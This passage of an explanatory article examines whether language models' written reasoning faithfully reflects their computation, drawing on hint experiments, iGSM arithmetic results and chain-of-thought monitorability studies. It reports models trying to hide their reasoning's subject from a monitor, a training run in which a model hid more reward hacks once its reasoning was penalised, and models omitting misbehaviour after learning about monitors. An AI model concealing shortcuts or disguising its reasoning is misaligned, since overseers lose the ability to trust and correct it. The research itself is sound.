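Other researchers directly compare a model's written steps with its internal activity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes work that looks for the content of those steps in the model's features and circuits. It also warns that a model trained to score well on one measure of faithfulness may not improve on another. So far, these methods are tools for research more than for everyday debugging.

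### When the text has to carry the work

Written steps can omit or misstate parts of the model's process and still be part of its calculation. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next, so when a problem needs more, some intermediate results must be in the text in some form.

A model can use a hint without mentioning it in its trace, because it only has to copy a letter. A model that has to follow 20 swaps, however, must write them out to get the right arrangement. The low acknowledgment rates in hint experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much of a long calculation would be missing from a trace.

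Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument in 2025. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes one of their experiments. A model had to solve a hard question in biology, chemistry or physics while making its reasoning appear to be about another of these subjects, and a second model read the reasoning and tried to detect the real subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally failed to hide the subject from it. METR summarizes the paper as finding that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. The test is demanding because the models had to hide something, which isn't the case when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

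On iGSM, a model needed a written trace more often as problems got harder. Without a trace, it solved every problem of up to four operations, 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with fifteen. With valid traces, it solved nearly all problems at each of these lengths, so it needed the trace for about three quarters of the fifteen-operation problems.

Many debugging tasks meet the condition, including long arithmetic, running a program by hand, tracking a changing state and recording which options a search has tried. Short sums and single facts usually don't. If a trace gives the wrong launch year for a telescope, the text shows the error but probably not why the model made it. Questions about motive, such as why the model preferred one option or whether the user's opinion swayed it, don't meet the condition either.

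The tool calls and results in an agent's log record what happened, because the software runs a search only when the agent requests one. But nothing in the software ensures that the reason the agent gives for the search is accurate.

Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model, and fewer tasks need them as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A current model may be able to solve a problem without writing out the intermediate results that a 2025 model needed to write out.

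Even where the argument holds, it doesn't guarantee that a trace is fully readable or correct. The scrambled iGSM traces helped the model with long problems even though part of each trace was unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues add that a necessary trace can still contain the wrong derivation. But if the model really used that derivation, it is what someone looking for an error wants to find.

### How training changes what models write

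Developers can accidentally train a model to leave more out of its written steps. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without really doing the task. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

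Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

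On these figures, the model mentioned 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training and left out 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the model would have mentioned about 80 of the 126 at the end and left out 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A reader would still have found most of the shortcuts at the end of training, but someone who judged the model by the number of shortcuts it mentioned would have thought it had improved.

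Deliberate experiments have produced similar results. Puduppully and colleagues cite work in which penalizing particular strings led models to encode their reasoning. In another study, models learned to leave misbehavior out of their traces after training only on documents that described a monitor.

Training that doesn't grade the written steps seems to do less harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior. Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness, since a trace can omit a lot and still contain enough information for a monitor to make these predictions. In almost all of the study's 24 test environments, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the model's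 actions and answers.

Models trained with rewards for results alone can still leave much of their process out of their written steps. Young reports that in Yanda Chen's experiments, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned more could often match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to follow, though it took more computation. An inspector can therefore rerun a failed problem with a higher reasoning setting, but the new trace may not contain the original error.

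Second, follow-up questions helped. The researchers kept the original trace in view and asked, for example, whether the model had meaningfully used the hint. The model's new chain of thought revealed more than its reply did. OpenAI calls this result preliminary. The addition study is another reason for caution, since a model can describe its own method fluently but inaccurately.

Until recently, models also seemed to have little deliberate control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing, but continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Further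 reinforcement learning cut one open model's compliance rate by more than a factor of ten.

A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase letters probably can't disguise that reasoning. But OpenAI acknowledges that following a style instruction is only a proxy for hiding something, and later evidence is less reassuring. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor. Google, in a statement that Davies and Bearman quote, calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

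In ordinary debugging, omitted steps matter more than a model's ability to control what it writes. When a model drops a carry, it is more likely to have done the sum without writing the carry down than to have hidden the mistake deliberately.

### What a clean or faulty trace supports

The following iGSM counts are one measured example of what a reader can infer about an answer from its trace. They are for the model trained on valid traces, at 23 operations.

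| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

Of the valid traces, 94% ended in a right answer. The program passed the other 6% because it doesn't check whether the model added or multiplied. Of the invalid traces, 68% ended in a wrong answer, and 94% of all wrong answers had a fault that the program could find. Checking the steps was therefore a good way to explain failures in this setting, but a right answer was a poor guide to whether the steps were sound. A person without the problem's exact structure would be worse at both explaining failures and judging whether the steps were sound.

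If an inspector checks every step against the question and finds the steps correct and complete, the answer is right, whatever the model did internally. But this check doesn't show that the model used those steps, or that it will handle harder problems of the same kind, on which the iGSM models' traces became much less reliable.

A clean trace is also weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a hint swayed the model, and the trace doesn't mention it. If swayed models acknowledge a hint with probability *r*, and models that ignore it never mention it, the chance that the hint mattered is now

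(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

The chance falls from 50% to about 23% with Young's overall rate of 0.697, but only to 39% with the rate for a supposed earlier answer, 0.355. Removing the hint and running the question again would be a more direct test.

When a model gives a wrong answer to a problem it couldn't have solved without writing out steps, the first uncorrected error in those steps is a likely cause, and the inspector can confirm this by editing or resampling that step. If the model could have answered without writing, it may have already chosen its answer and made the error while arguing for it. In that case, the inspector should look at the prompt before repairing the step.

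A wrong step before a correct answer may not have affected that answer. It is still worth recording, because many such steps in iGSM would have led to a wrong answer with different numbers.
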